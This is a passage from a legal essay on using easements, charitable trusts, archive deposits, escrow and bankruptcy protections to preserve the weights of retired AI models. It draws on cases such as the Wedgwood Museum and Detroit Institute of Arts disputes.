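Registration should bind every later owner, including one who never searched the registry. The duty should survive a missed renewal, which can end a security interest. In *Reinventing Conservation Easements* (2005), Pidot, an environmental lawyer for the state of Maine, warned that future generations might be unable to discover the terms, holders or even locations of many land easements. Pidot supported easements but thought they needed better tracking and stronger holders. For weights, the registrar could ask each holder to confirm its details every five years and transfer the easement to a named backup if the holder didn't reply.

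Holders should be charities or public bodies whose purposes include preserving scientific or historical records. They also need enough security expertise to handle valuable secrets, and should not be controlled by the developer, its lenders or its competitors. The tax regulation lets a land trust hold an easement without a dedicated fund. The statute for weights should be stricter, because weights could be lost over an unpaid bill. It should require a dedicated fund for monitoring and legal costs before registration.

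Copies have no counterpart in land law. The easement should attach only to a stated number of preserved copies, for the same reason as a covenant. If one of these copies fails, the owner should have to replace it from another. A customer or cloud provider that holds an ordinary working copy would have no duties. A buyer who does not want to keep the files should be able to end its own duty by giving the easement holder a complete sealed copy and enough money to look after it. This option, which land law can't offer, would make the burden much easier for buyers to accept.

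Lenders with an earlier security interest should keep their priority unless they consent in writing. Their consent should cover foreclosure, a bid made with the debt instead of cash, and any insurance money. Later lenders would take the weights subject to the easement. The exception for dangerous models could follow the contract wording already proposed, plus two rules that only a legislature can make: a public authority's order to delete would override the easement, and an owner that obeyed the order would be immune from suit.

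A state statute could improve the easement holder's position in bankruptcy without mentioning bankruptcy. If it provided that every buyer takes weights subject to a registered easement, a trustee could not argue that state law permits a sale free of the easement. The statute would also establish that such rights can exist, so a trustee could not dispute the point. And if it made delivery of a sealed copy the only substitute for performance, no court could compel the holder to accept money. The holder would still have to object to a sale promptly.

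Only Congress could remove the remaining doubt. It could amend the Bankruptcy Code to allow registered weights to be sold only if the buyer assumed the duty to preserve them or the trustee first delivered a sealed copy. It could also require a trustee to offer the files to the holder before abandoning them. Congress has already written special bankruptcy rules for customer data and for tenants, so there is precedent for this.

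A state statute has a further weakness because a buyer could move the weights abroad in minutes. Delaware could impose the duty on companies incorporated there, including Anthropic, but a foreign court might not enforce it against that buyer.

### The case against a statute

Creditors would bear some of the cost. At the same 3 percent return, fifty years of the $50,000 a year assumed earlier for security, audits and restarts comes to about $1.3 million in today's money. A retired model that would otherwise sell for $3 million might bring only $1.7 million if the buyer had to pay for all of this work. The loss would be much smaller if a separate fund paid for it. Courts can measure such losses. In *In re De Koning*, a California case summarized by Levin (2018), the judge considered whether an easement had reduced the land's value below the senior debt and found that it had not.

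The answer in *Gouveia*, that creditors could have read the records, is adequate for banks but not for unpaid employees or people injured by the company's product, who never had a chance to search a register and charge more for the risk. A statute could protect them by barring registration when the developer is insolvent or the easement would make it so, and by letting a court cancel easements granted in breach of that rule.

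An easement could also delay a needed deletion. The Pennsylvania land trust's dispute lasted ten years, but a model that thieves could use to build a weapon might cause harm within a week. Letting the owner take the files offline immediately would reduce this danger but not remove it. The exception would also be harder to correct than a contract term, because the parties would need a court to change a registered right. Häggström's objection to preservation promises is therefore stronger against a statute than against a contract, and a legislature should prefer a renewable term of perhaps ten years to a permanent easement.

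It is also unclear whether a statute would be worth the effort. Charities needed easements because landscapes cannot be copied, but a developer can already give an archive a copy of a model, which would survive if a later owner deleted the original. A statute would add most where developers refuse to let any copy leave their control. Those developers may also be the least willing to register an easement, unless a government makes it a condition of a contract or subsidy.

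## Placing weights in a charitable trust

A developer can put a copy of a model in trust under existing law, whereas charities had to wait for legislatures to create conservation easements. Trust law lets one person own property for a purpose instead of for their own benefit, and it generally protects that property from the owner's creditors.

### How a trust splits ownership

An owner, called the settlor, can create a trust by declaring that she holds some of her property as trustee, or by transferring the property to someone else to hold as trustee. The trustee has legal title, so it can sign contracts about the property and sue people who steal it. The beneficiaries have the equitable interest, which is the right to benefit from the property. In a charitable trust, the public takes their place. The Michigan Attorney General's *Opinion No. 7272* (2013) explains that a settlor historically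 needed no special words, only an intention to put the property under a legal duty to serve a charitable purpose. English courts look for a similar intention, and courts in both countries must be able to tell which property the trust covers.

If a trustee goes bankrupt, only its legal title to the trust property enters the estate under section 541(d) of the Bankruptcy Code, because the trustee has no equitable interest in it. The estate therefore can't sell the property to pay the trustee's own creditors, and a court can appoint a new trustee.

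A trust does not fully protect the weights. A trustee may use trust property to pay debts it properly incurred in running the trust, and an unpaid creditor can sometimes use that right to claim against the property. If a trustee wrongly sells the property to someone who pays for it and doesn't know about the trust, the buyer usually keeps it. If the donor goes bankrupt, the bankruptcy trustee can also undo some of the donor's earlier gifts, including gifts to a trust.

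American law probably allows weights to be trust property, because the Supreme Court observed in *Monsanto* that a trade secret can be the subject of a trust. An English court might object that information is not property. The trust deed can avoid that objection by listing things that certainly are property, namely the drives and the trustee's contractual rights to keep and use the files on them.

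### Choosing the trustee

A developer could declare itself trustee of one archival copy by signing a single page. It would not have to move the copy off its premises or reveal its secrets to outsiders. But if the developer went bankrupt, its own records would be the only evidence of which of several identical files belonged to the trust. If engineers had used the archival copy for ordinary work, creditors would argue that the trust existed only on paper.

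A self-declared trust also leaves the developer's directors to supervise the developer. After a share purchase, the buyer would choose those directors. The directors would still have to obey the trust, but the people most likely to notice a breach would work for the company that committed it.

An independent trustee avoids these problems. A buyer of the developer doesn't acquire the trustee, and a signed transfer to an outside body is easier to prove than a company's declaration about its own files. The trustee does need somewhere secure to keep the copy. The developer could store it while the trustee owns it, but the copy could still disappear if the developer stopped paying for storage.

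### All the rights or one copy

The developer must also decide how much to transfer. It could assign the trade secret and any copyright in a model to the trustee and take back a license to use the model commercially. If the developer later went bankrupt, its estate would hold only the license. A buyer could acquire only that license, which could forbid deletion.

The developer could instead give the trustee one copy and a license only to store it, check it, move it to new drives and release it on stated conditions. The developer would keep all its other rights.

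| | All rights, with a license back | One copy, with a narrow license |
|---|---|---|
| What a bankrupt developer's estate contains | The license | The developer's own copies and the trade secret |
| Whether the trustee can object if a buyer deletes its own copy | Yes, if the license forbids it | No, but the model survives |
| What creditors lose | Control of the asset, and whatever the license's limits take off its price | The value of exclusive possession |
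| Main difficulty | Lenders will resist, and the charity may appear to serve the developer | The license must outlast the developer and the first trustee |

Transferring all the rights gives the trustee more control, but a developer is unlikely to do it for a model it still sells. Even for a retired model, the arrangement might not qualify as charitable. A charity is allowed to benefit a private company only incidentally, and a trust whose main activity is licensing a valuable asset back to its donor could break that rule. As owner of the rights, the trustee would also be an obvious target for copyright claims and deletion orders.

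One copy is enough for most purposes. In the earlier example, a sealed copy held by an outsider reduced a $3 million sale price by $100,000, so a developer or its lender has little reason to refuse. The license should be irrevocable and bind anyone who later acquires the trade secret. It should also pass to each new trustee automatically, without further consent from the developer.

### Whether preserving models is charitable

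A trust for a charitable purpose can last indefinitely, and a public official can enforce it. The Michigan statute quoted by the state's Attorney General defines charitable purposes to include education, science and anything else "beneficial to the community". Most states use similar wording. England's Charities Act 2011 lists education, heritage and science, and separately requires a benefit to the public.

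Scientific research is the easiest charitable purpose to defend. Researchers have published thousands of experiments on models that the public can no longer use, and nobody can repeat those experiments without the weights. English courts have accepted much less promising research. In *Re Hopkins' Will Trusts* (1965), a judge upheld a gift to search for manuscripts that might prove Francis Bacon wrote Shakespeare's plays, because finding them would be of the highest value to history and literature.

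The case for heritage depends more on which models the trust keeps. In *Re Pinion* (1965), a man left his studio and its contents to be shown as a museum. Experts thought the collection worthless, and the Court of Appeal refused to treat the gift as charitable, with one judge calling the contents "this mass of junk". The first widely used chatbots should easily qualify as worth preserving, but a minor update to one of them might not. A settlor should collect statements from historians and researchers about the models' value when creating the trust.

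Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. A museum benefits the public by showing its collection, whereas a sealed copy of a model's weights may go unseen for decades. A delayed benefit can be enough, since libraries accept private papers that must stay closed for many years. But if the deed never allows anyone to use the files, a court could reasonably question whether the public benefits. The deed should therefore say when qualified researchers may run the model and require them to publish what they learn. Until then, the trustee can publish a catalog of its models. Accepting models from several developers will also make the trust look less like a backup service for one company.

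### Benefit to the model itself

Some settlors will want to preserve a model for its own sake. The closest precedent is *Re Wedgwood* (1915), which is unrelated to the museum case discussed below. A woman had left property for the protection and benefit of animals. The Court of Appeal held that the trust was charitable because kindness to animals improves people, by encouraging humane feelings and discouraging cruelty, and not because of the animals' own welfare.

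A lawyer could apply that reasoning to AI models without proving that models have feelings. If people who treat lifelike systems with care become kinder to one another, a trust that encourages such care benefits the public. But the judges in 1915 could assume that animals suffer, while there is no similar agreement about models, and a modern judge would want evidence that storing files changes anyone's behavior.

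In *Re Grove-Grady* (1929), the Court of Appeal also limited the principle. It held that a refuge where animals would live free from human interference was not charitable, because the public gained nothing from a place it could not enter. A sealed archive kept only for its models' benefit would be in a similar position.

Adding the model's welfare as a further purpose could defeat the whole trust, because English law requires a charitable trust to have exclusively charitable purposes. In *Chichester Diocesan Fund v Simpson* (1944), a large gift failed because the will said "charitable or benevolent", and some benevolent purposes are not charitable. The deed should therefore name only science, education and heritage as its purposes. The settlor can mention concern for the models as a motive in the introduction.

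American law has a separate rule for animals. Section 408 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law adopted in most states, allows a trust for the care of a particular animal. The West Virginia Legislature's *Trust for care of animal* follows it closely. The animal must be alive during the settlor's lifetime, and the trust ends when the animal dies. The settlor or a court can appoint someone to enforce the trust, and anyone interested in the animal's welfare can ask the court to make an appointment. Before such statutes, a trustee could usually choose to carry out the settlor's wishes, but nobody could compel the trustee to do so. Trusts under the Code are "valid and enforceable", according to the official comment reproduced by the Animal Legal & Historical Center (2006).

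Section 408 as written can't cover a model, because a set of weights is not an animal and a company has no lifetime in the section's sense. But the section shows that American law can protect something that isn't a legal person by letting a human go to court for it. A legislature that wanted trusts for models could copy most of section 408.

### Trusts for a purpose that is not charitable

A settlor who can't show a public benefit, or doesn't want to promise access, can consider a non-charitable purpose trust. Section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code allows one for any valid purpose, but normally for no more than 21 years. The Iowa Legislature's *Honorary trusts* (2000) and Colorado's version, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, apply the same limit even if the deed sets a longer term.

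A trust signed in 2026 would therefore end in 2047, less than halfway through the fifty-year term in the specimen clause. Under the Code, property the trust no longer needs generally goes back to the settlor or the settlor's successors, as it does for animal trusts under Missouri's *Mo. Ann. Stat. § 456.4-408*. The preserved copy could then go to the company that bought the developer and deleted every other copy. The deed should name a charity to receive it instead.

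Delaware allows purpose trusts without the 21-year limit, and a developer based elsewhere can normally use Delaware law by appointing a Delaware trustee. Oregon has added a "stewardship trust" to its code, according to Oregon Public Law's *ORS 130.185*, but designed it to own businesses. English law does not recognize most non-charitable purpose trusts, with small exceptions for matters such as pets and graves. Jersey, a British Crown dependency with its own law, allows them to last indefinitely if the trust deed appoints an enforcer.

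A purpose trust can be set up openly for the model's sake, but it is unlikely to receive the tax exemptions a charity does. It also has no attorney general to enforce it, so the deed should name an enforcer who is independent of the developer and specify who appoints the next one.

### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

At least nine American state legislatures have considered or passed laws declaring that AI cannot be conscious, be a legal person or have moral status, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an opinion article in The Regulatory Review. The article criticizes these laws for having no expiry date. Idaho, Utah and North Dakota have barred government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Tennessee joined them in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI from the meaning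 of "person" in its statutes (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*, 2025).

These laws hardly affect a trust that owns weights, because the trustee is a human or a company, the public benefits, and the model is the property. The laws do rule out naming the model as a beneficiary with rights, but it could not have enforced those rights anyway. They might also hurt a trust justified by the model's welfare. Missouri's bill would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes of state law, and a judge there would struggle to find that a trust benefited an AI system.

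An Ohio bill, H.B. 469, would prevent AI systems from owning property (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Another clause, quoted in the commentary *Ohio House Bill 469*, says that all assets "associated with an AI system" belong to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Creditors of a bankrupt developer could argue that a preserved copy of its model is such an asset and still belongs to the developer. The trustee holding the copy would answer that the clause is meant to stop software from holding property and doesn't cancel a transfer between two companies. The trustee's reading seems better, but if the bill passes, a drafter should still choose another state's law and a trustee outside Ohio.

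### Who can enforce the trust

In most states the attorney general enforces charitable trusts for the public. Michigan's statute, as quoted by the state's attorney general, directs that office to represent "the uncertain or indefinite beneficiaries" of such trusts. Ordinary members of the public usually cannot sue, which is why the Wyoming resident lost his case over the ranch easement. The Uniform Trust Code also lets the settlor sue, but that right is of little use if the settlor is a company whose new owner wants the weights deleted.

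An attorney general oversees thousands of charities and may never learn that a trustee has stopped checking its files. The deed should therefore require the trustee to report every year and to send notice of any failed proof within days. It should also appoint a second trustee, who could sue the first, or another body with a contractual right to see the records. An elected attorney general in a state that has declared AI non-sentient is more likely to defend a scientific collection than the interests of a model, which is another reason to put science first in the deed.

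### Changing a purpose that no longer works

A trust meant to last for generations may outlive the conditions that made it sensible. If its charitable purpose becomes impossible or impractical, a court can use a power called cy pres to substitute a purpose close to the original. The Uniform Trust Code also lets courts do this when a purpose has become wasteful.

A British case shows how closely a court may keep to a donor's intention. In 1928 an anonymous donor gave about £500,000 to be invested until it could pay off the whole national debt. The fund grew to about £600 million, but the debt passed £2 trillion, putting the goal out of reach. XXIV Old Buildings' *Private Client Update* (2022) reports that the High Court held that the trust was valid but had failed. The Attorney General then proposed using the money to reduce the debt, while the trustee wanted to transfer it to a new company.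 Serle Court's *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services Ltd* explains that the judge did not think social and economic conditions justified changing the purpose to general charity. He approved the payment towards the debt, although it covered less than a thousandth of it.

If nobody in 2070 can run a model's software, a court following that approach would probably let the trustee spend money on an emulator, or move the collection to a better-equipped archive, before allowing it to drop the model. But the court's power to act against waste could also help a trustee that no longer wants to pay for storage. The deed should state that the files have value even when nobody uses them, and should name an archive to take over before anyone asks a judge to change the trust's purpose. The deed also needs its own safety exception, because cy pres is too slow for a dangerous model. The two judgments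 about the debt fund came more than a year apart.

### The Wedgwood Museum

The pottery maker Josiah Wedgwood and Sons spent decades building a historical collection of about 10,000 pieces. In 1962 it set up a separate charitable company, Wedgwood Museum Trust Limited, to own the collection so that it would be safe if the pottery business failed. Two years later, after its bankers had released their claim over the collection, the pottery company gave it to the charitable company by handing over a single vase from 1769, which represented everything on an attached list. Shareholders were told that the collection would now be permanent and that nobody could sell it.

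The Wedgwood group collapsed in 2009. By then the museum company employed its own staff, who belonged to the group's pension plan. Under pension law, the last solvent employer in a plan could become liable for the whole plan's deficit. The other employers had become insolvent, so the museum company owed an estimated £134.7 million. Its own employees' share would have been about £100,000. The collection was worth between £11.5 million and £18 million.

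The administrators asked the High Court whether they could use the collection to pay creditors. In *Young & Anor v HM Attorney General & Ors*, Purle (2011) said they could. The Attorney General had argued that everyone involved in the gift wanted a permanent collection, so the museum company must have received it on charitable trust. The judge accepted that they had wanted this, but the 1964 deed said only that two men accepted the vase "on trust for" the museum company. The company was therefore the owner, even though it had the word "Trust" in its name.

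The museum company's rules restricted sales from the collection, but Purle held that such a restriction lapses when the company becomes insolvent. He called this "the critical difference between a charitable company and a charitable trust". Gifts from individuals were not protected either. Phoebe Wedgwood had given a family portrait by George Stubbs "on the understanding" that the museum would display it prominently, but Purle did not think those words created a trust. An earlier draft of her will had set stricter conditions and named another recipient if the company could not meet them. He said the facts would have been very different if she had kept those terms.

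In 2014 a public appeal raised £15.75 million to buy the collection, which now belongs to the Victoria and Albert Museum. The pottery survived because donors paid for it a second time. Retired weights might not attract such donors, and an administrator can delete files much more easily than destroy 10,000 pots.

A nonprofit archive is usually a company, so a developer that gives it weights outright could repeat the mistake of 1964. American law protects such gifts somewhat better. The Michigan Attorney General cites a 2010 New York decision that stopped a dissolving nonprofit from paying its debts by selling objects donated for public display. Section 363(d) of the Bankruptcy Code also requires a bankrupt nonprofit to follow state law on transferring charitable property. But the drafter can avoid relying on either rule by writing that the archive receives the files "as trustee of a charitable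 trust for the purposes below, and not as its own property".

The pension debt might have put the collection at risk even if it had been held in trust, because the judge left open whether creditors could have reached it through the trustee's right to repay itself from trust assets. The trustee of the weights should therefore have no employees, pension plan or other business. A separate company can employ the engineers and bill the trust for their work.

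### The Detroit Institute of Arts

When Detroit filed for bankruptcy in July 2013, it held legal title to one of America's best art collections, which a 2014 appraisal valued at up to $4.6 billion. Several creditors wanted the city to sell the art or borrow against it.

A nonprofit corporation founded the museum in 1885 under a statute that prohibited it from selling its general collection. In 1915 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the city could not give public money to a private corporation, even one that ran a museum, so in 1919 the legislature let the corporation transfer its art to the city, on condition that the city "faithfully" used it for the museum's original purposes. The city later added works of its own and bought about 5 percent of the collection outright, according to The American Lawyer.

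A month before the bankruptcy, the Michigan Attorney General published an opinion that the city held all the art in charitable trust. In his view, the 1919 transfer gave the city only legal title, while the equitable interest stayed with the people of Michigan. He thought the trust also covered works the city had bought, because the city had added them to a collection with a single charitable purpose. He also noted that the city had never listed the collection as a financial asset in its accounts, although it did list other public art.

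Creditors pointed to the museum's operating agreement, under which the city would keep "title to and ownership of" the collection. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *Supplemental Opinion Regarding Plan Confirmation, Approving Settlements, and Approving Exit Financing* (2014) found substantial evidence for the creditors' position, but concluded that the museum and the Attorney General "would almost certainly prevail". The judge never had to decide the question, because the parties settled. Rhodes's *Oral Opinion on the Record* (2014) noted that creditors had admitted they never considered the art when they lent the city money.

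Under the settlement, charitable foundations promised $366 million over twenty years, and the museum agreed to raise another $100 million. Michigan contributed $194.8 million immediately, which the parties treated as equal to $350 million over the same period. The total of $816 million went to the city's pension funds. In return, the city transferred the art to the museum's nonprofit corporation, which holds it in perpetual charitable trust, free of creditors' claims. The Attorney General approved the deal, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Michigan Attorney General Approves Deal to Protect Art in Detroit Bankruptcy*.

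The Detroit case supports placing weights in a trust less strongly than its outcome suggests. Creditors cannot force a bankrupt city to sell its property, but a bankrupt developer may have a trustee whose job is to sell everything. The museum also had wealthy supporters. After a sale, other museums would probably have refused to work with it, and the city's neighbors could have canceled the taxes that paid almost 70 percent of its operating budget. Few people would retaliate against a developer's creditors over the loss of an old model.

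The Detroit museum had to prove its trust from a 1919 statute, minutes of meetings, later contracts and an inscription on the front of the building. Even though the judge agreed with it, it faced years of expensive litigation. A developer can spare its trustee most of that by signing one deed under which the trustee holds legal title only. Each new model should enter the trust through a signed schedule to the same deed, so that nobody can argue later deliveries were on different terms. The accounts should agree with the deed. Detroit's accounts supported the claim that a trust existed, while the Wedgwood company's accounts described the collection as its own.

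### A trust that elects directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described in 2023 as a purpose trust under Delaware law, holds a special class of shares that carries the right to elect directors. But the company itself owns the weights.

While the company is solvent, directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could refuse to sell to a buyer who plans to delete old models, or insist on a preservation term in the contract. Once an asset sale is complete, the Trust has no claim against the buyer. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, the bankruptcy trustee takes control of the property from the board, so the Trust's right to choose directors no longer protects the weights. Before a liquidation, the same directors could approve a gift of copies of the weights to a separate charitable trust.

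## Depositing a copy with an archive or escrow agent

The trustee of a preserved model needs somewhere to keep the files, and a developer that doesn't want to create a trust can hand a copy directly to an outside body. In both cases the developer keeps its own copy. It can lend the other copy to an archive, give it away, place it in escrow or publish it. These arrangements differ mainly in who owns the copy and who can take it back.

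| Arrangement | Who owns the copy | Who can take it back | What a buyer of the developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan to an archive | The developer | The developer, usually after notice | Withdraw the copy and delete it |
| Deed of gift with a long embargo | The archive | Nobody, unless the deed allows it | Enforce the confidentiality terms |
| Commercial escrow | Usually the developer | The developer, if the agreement ends without a release | Contest a release or let the agreement lapse |
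| Public release | Each person who downloads it | Nobody | Stop hosting the files |

### Lending a copy

Archivists designed most of their loan agreements for paper, but several now cover digital files. The Public Record Office of Northern Ireland's standard form, the *Deposit on Loan Agreement* (2021), applies to electronic and digital documents. Cumbria Archives, in northern England, borrows digital objects for at least 20 years and lets the lender turn the loan into a gift at any time.

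The lender normally keeps a right to withdraw its property. The National Library of Scotland's *Deposit Agreement* (2015) runs for thirty years and allows early withdrawal only in exceptional circumstances, with six months' notice and a charge for storage. Norfolk Record Office's *General conditions for deposit of archives* require only reasonable notice.

Under Canterbury Cathedral Archives' *Terms of Agreement for the Loan (‘Deposit’) of Records* (2012), the depositor includes any "successor in title". On these terms, a company that bought the weights, including the copy on loan, would take over the right to withdraw that copy. A trustee in bankruptcy could also try to withdraw it, because it still belongs to the developer. A loan therefore gives little protection against a sale, although it does protect the model against a fire at the developer's premises.

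Under the Scottish form, a depositor that wants to sell must first offer the items to the library, which has six months to agree a price. An archive with this right would at least hear about a sale before it happened.

Other terms would work badly for weights. If the depositor hasn't collected its property when the thirty years end, the National Library of Scotland may use it as it sees fit, and all access restrictions lapse. A dissolved developer can't collect anything, so its trade secrets could then become open to readers. The library also owns any copies it makes. Those might only be photographs if the deposit is a manuscript, but an archive copies digital files whenever it replaces a drive. After the first replacement, the library might own the only copy it still held. An agreement for weights should specify who owns such copies.

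### Giving a copy away

The Society of American Archivists says most American archives refuse loans because they can't afford to look after things they don't own. They prefer a deed of gift, which transfers ownership when the parties sign it or when the archive receives the material. Some accept deposits for a fee, according to the society's *Donating Your Organization's Records to a Repository*.

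*The Gift and the Deed* (Peterson, 1979) lists the legal elements of a gift as a clear offer, acceptance and delivery. A developer that gives an archive an encrypted file but keeps the whole key may not have completed delivery. A bankruptcy trustee could argue that the archive received only meaningless data and that the developer never gave up control.

Archives generally accept access restrictions that last for a limited, clearly stated period. They would probably resist an embargo "until release is safe". A deed could instead close the files until January 1, 2051, and then open them to researchers approved by a named panel.

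A developer would also have to change some common terms in the deed. The Society of American Archivists says an archive may ask donors of digital files not to give the same files to anyone else, which would prevent the developer from storing them with several operators. Archivists may convert files to new formats unless the deed says otherwise. Converting weights to a lower numerical precision changes how the model behaves, so the deed should require the archive to keep the original even if it converts a copy.

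Archives also discard things. *Deposit your title deeds*, a British leaflet about old property documents, explains that record offices return unwanted loans but destroy unwanted gifts unless the donor strikes out the clause allowing it. The deed depositing a model should require the archive to send unwanted files to a second archive, because returning them to the developer might mean giving them to the successor that deleted the original.

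### Whether any institution accepts weights

Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive that the French research institute Inria launched in 2016, collects publicly available source code. It does not actively collect binaries, which are files for machines to run, but it keeps any that it finds in a software repository, so published weights could enter the archive that way. However, programmers often store large weights outside the repository's main history and leave only a pointer there, so the archive might copy the pointer but not the weights.

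Sealed copies do not fit Software Heritage's purpose. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* advise people who don't want their projects copied to make them private. The size of model weights is another difficulty. According to *Archive copies*, the main store held about 12 billion files in September 2022, with a median size of 3 kilobytes and a compressed total of about 800 terabytes. Four hundred two-terabyte models would take up as much space. The archive is better suited to preserving a model's inference code, if the developer is willing to publish it.

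The Computer History Museum in California has obtained an AI system's source code from a successor to its original owner. In 2020 the museum's curator Hansen Hsu asked to publish the code of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of AI. Google owned the rights because it had bought the creators' company. Hsu (2025) recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that the museum and a Google team worked on the release for five years and had to identify the right version among many. In *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025), the museum promises to preserve the code for the long term.

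AlexNet was famous and Google cooperated, but a museum asking a less helpful owner for an obscure model might get nothing. If AlexNet's creators had signed a deed of gift in 2012, the museum would not have needed Google's permission.

Legal deposit laws require publishers to supply copies of their works to national libraries, but these laws generally do not cover a company's unpublished secrets. National libraries, Software Heritage and the Computer History Museum do not appear to offer to hold the sealed weights of commercial models, though escrow companies do offer this. A developer that wants a public-interest archive to hold its weights would probably have to negotiate the first such deposit.

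### How escrow works

Businesses use software escrow so that they can keep running a program if its supplier fails. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* offers the same service for AI systems, including their weights. This is a sales page, so it is evidence of what customers can buy and not of how well releases work in practice. The process it describes has five main stages:

1. **Deposit.** The developer, the customer and the escrow agent sign an agreement. The developer then delivers the weights, configuration and anything else a competent team would need to run the system.
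2. **Verification.** The agent checks that the files are complete and undamaged. At the highest level of service, engineers try to rebuild and run the system in an isolated environment.
3. **Trigger.** The customer tells the agent that an event listed in the agreement has happened and asks for the files.
4. **Dispute.** The agent notifies the developer, which has a limited time to object. If it does, the agreement should say whether an arbitrator or a court decides.
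5. **Release.** The agent delivers the files, which the customer may use only as the agreement allows.

An archive could take the customer's place, but it would need different terms. Codekeeper updates deposits every day to match the customer's current system. If an update overwrote the previous version, the escrow would lose the model the archive wanted. The agreement should require a separate, permanent deposit for each version.

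Codekeeper lists several events that can trigger release, including the withdrawal of a particular model version, a change of ownership that affects support, and insolvency, which is an unreliable trigger in the United States. Withdrawal suits preservation best because the developer can complete the release while it is still financially healthy. A useful second trigger would be the developer's failure to prove on time that it still holds its own copy.

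Suppose the developer fails to provide a proof due on March 1 and objects when the archive asks for its copy. An arbitrator may need several months to decide, but the delay doesn't endanger the model as long as the agent must keep the deposit until the dispute ends. This is an advantage over going to court to stop a developer from deleting its only copy.

The weak point of escrow is funding, because agreements commonly end if nobody pays the agent, which then returns or destroys the deposit. The agreement should let the archive pay the fees itself and require the agent to offer the archive the files before ending the service.

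### How section 365(n) protects a licensee

In *Lubrizol* (1985), a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company reject a technology license and so end the licensee's right to use the technology. Congress reversed that result for most intellectual property with *Public Law 100-506* (1988), which added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code.

If the trustee rejects a license, the licensee can either treat the license as terminated and claim damages or keep its existing rights for the rest of the term, plus any extension it is entitled to. A licensee that keeps its rights must go on paying royalties and gives up certain claims against the estate. If the contract entitles the licensee to a copy, the trustee must supply one on written request. The trustee also may not interfere with the licensee's right to obtain the material from "another entity", which can be an escrow agent.

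These protections cover the license and any agreement "supplementary" to it. Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009) says this should include technology escrow. *Drafting Exercises*, on Eric Goldman's website, has a sample clause in which the licensor acknowledges that the escrow agreement is supplementary, to avoid argument. An archive should ask for the same acknowledgment.

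Weights should count as intellectual property while they remain secret, because the definition in *Section 101(35A) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (U.S. Congress, 2010) includes trade secrets as well as works protected by copyright. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Intellectual Property Bankruptcy Protection Act* (1988), called for a liberal reading that would cover electronic media as well as the rights in their contents.

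The committee's version of the bill also protected "confidential research or development information", because some states defined trade secrets narrowly. Congress left those words out of the final law. If a model's weights leaked and lost their trade secret status, a licensee would have to rely on copyright, which may not cover weights. But a leaked model is much harder to lose, so this gap does little harm to preservation.

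An archive is less certain to count as a licensee. A contract that only requires it to store a sealed drive looks more like warehousing than a license of intellectual property. The developer should therefore grant the archive an express license to hold, copy and examine the weights for preservation, and eventually to let approved researchers run them. The license should also entitle the archive to a complete copy of each model.

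Section 365(n) protects the material as it existed when the bankruptcy began. Suppose a developer has released Model B and is halfway through training Model C when it files for bankruptcy. Its contract with an archive licenses each model to the archive from the day the developer retires it. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that protection extends to licenses that take effect upon a future event, so the archive has a good claim to the existing weights of Model B. But the archive cannot make the trustee finish Model C or repair the inference code.

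The section applies only in American bankruptcy cases, and English law has no equivalent. A licensee of an English developer should get its copy before the developer becomes insolvent.

### Whether a sale can override the license

Section 365(n) concerns the rejection of a contract, and the Bankruptcy Code doesn't specify whether that section prevails over a free and clear sale under section 363(f). Materials from the American Bankruptcy Institute say that such a sale may be free of claims, and a trustee would argue that the buyer also takes the weights free of the license.

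The decision most favorable to licensees is *In re Crumbs Bake Shop* (2014), in which a New Jersey bankruptcy judge held that a sale had not ended trademark licenses. He reasoned that the specific protection for licensees outweighed the general power to sell, and that the licensees had not consented to losing their rights. But the statutory definition of intellectual property omits trademarks, other courts need not follow him, and *Qualitech*, which concerned a lease, supports the opposite view by analogy. In *FutureSource v. Reuters* (2002), the appeals court that later decided *Qualitech* treated a licensee's failure to object to a sale as consent.

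An archive should therefore object to any proposed sale that might affect its license and ask the judge to state in the sale order that the license survives. If a sale did end the license, the archive would still own its drives but might have no permission to keep the secret weights on them, and the buyer could demand that it erase the copy. The archive could answer that it received the copy and a permanent right to keep it before the bankruptcy, so the estate could not sell either one. This argument is much stronger if the archive received the copy under a deed of gift rather than as a loan.

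### Building a sealed copy

An auditor should test the copy against the live service and record its fingerprint before the developer encrypts the files with a new random key. The archive can check the encrypted copy every month without the key.

Losing the key would be as bad as losing the weights, so several institutions should share it. Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. To let any three of five holders recover a key *k*, the developer chooses random numbers *a* and *b* and forms the curve

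*f*(*x*) = *k* + *ax* + *bx*²

It gives each holder one point on the curve and destroys its own record of *k*, *a* and *b*. Any three points determine the curve, and its value at *x* = 0 is the key. Two holders together learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a curve through both of their points. In practice, computers do this arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.

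Suppose each holder has a 10 percent chance of losing its share during the embargo, and these losses are independent. The chance that fewer than three shares survive is about 0.9 percent. If opening the files required all five shares, the chance of losing the model would be 41 percent. If a thief has a 5 percent chance of stealing each share, the chance that the thief gets at least three is about 0.1 percent.

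The developer should hold no more than one share. With three, it could open the copy alone or block anyone else from opening it, and a buyer of the company would acquire that power. Even with two, it could block the others if one of them lost its share. The other holders should be institutions with different owners, rather than individuals, who may die during the embargo.

Encryption that is strong today may weaken over fifty years. The archive can add a stronger layer around the old one without decrypting the files, but this won't protect copies stolen earlier.

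### Keeping the copy secret

To preserve trade secret protection, the archive must limit who can access the files and record every access attempt. It should send these logs to an outside body each day, because an employee who steals a drive might also alter the archive's own records. The contract should restrict staff to storing and checking the copy until the embargo ends.

Standard confidentiality agreements often require the recipient to return or destroy confidential material when its owner asks. If the deposit contract kept that clause, a successor could end the preservation arrangement just by asking for the copy to be returned or destroyed.

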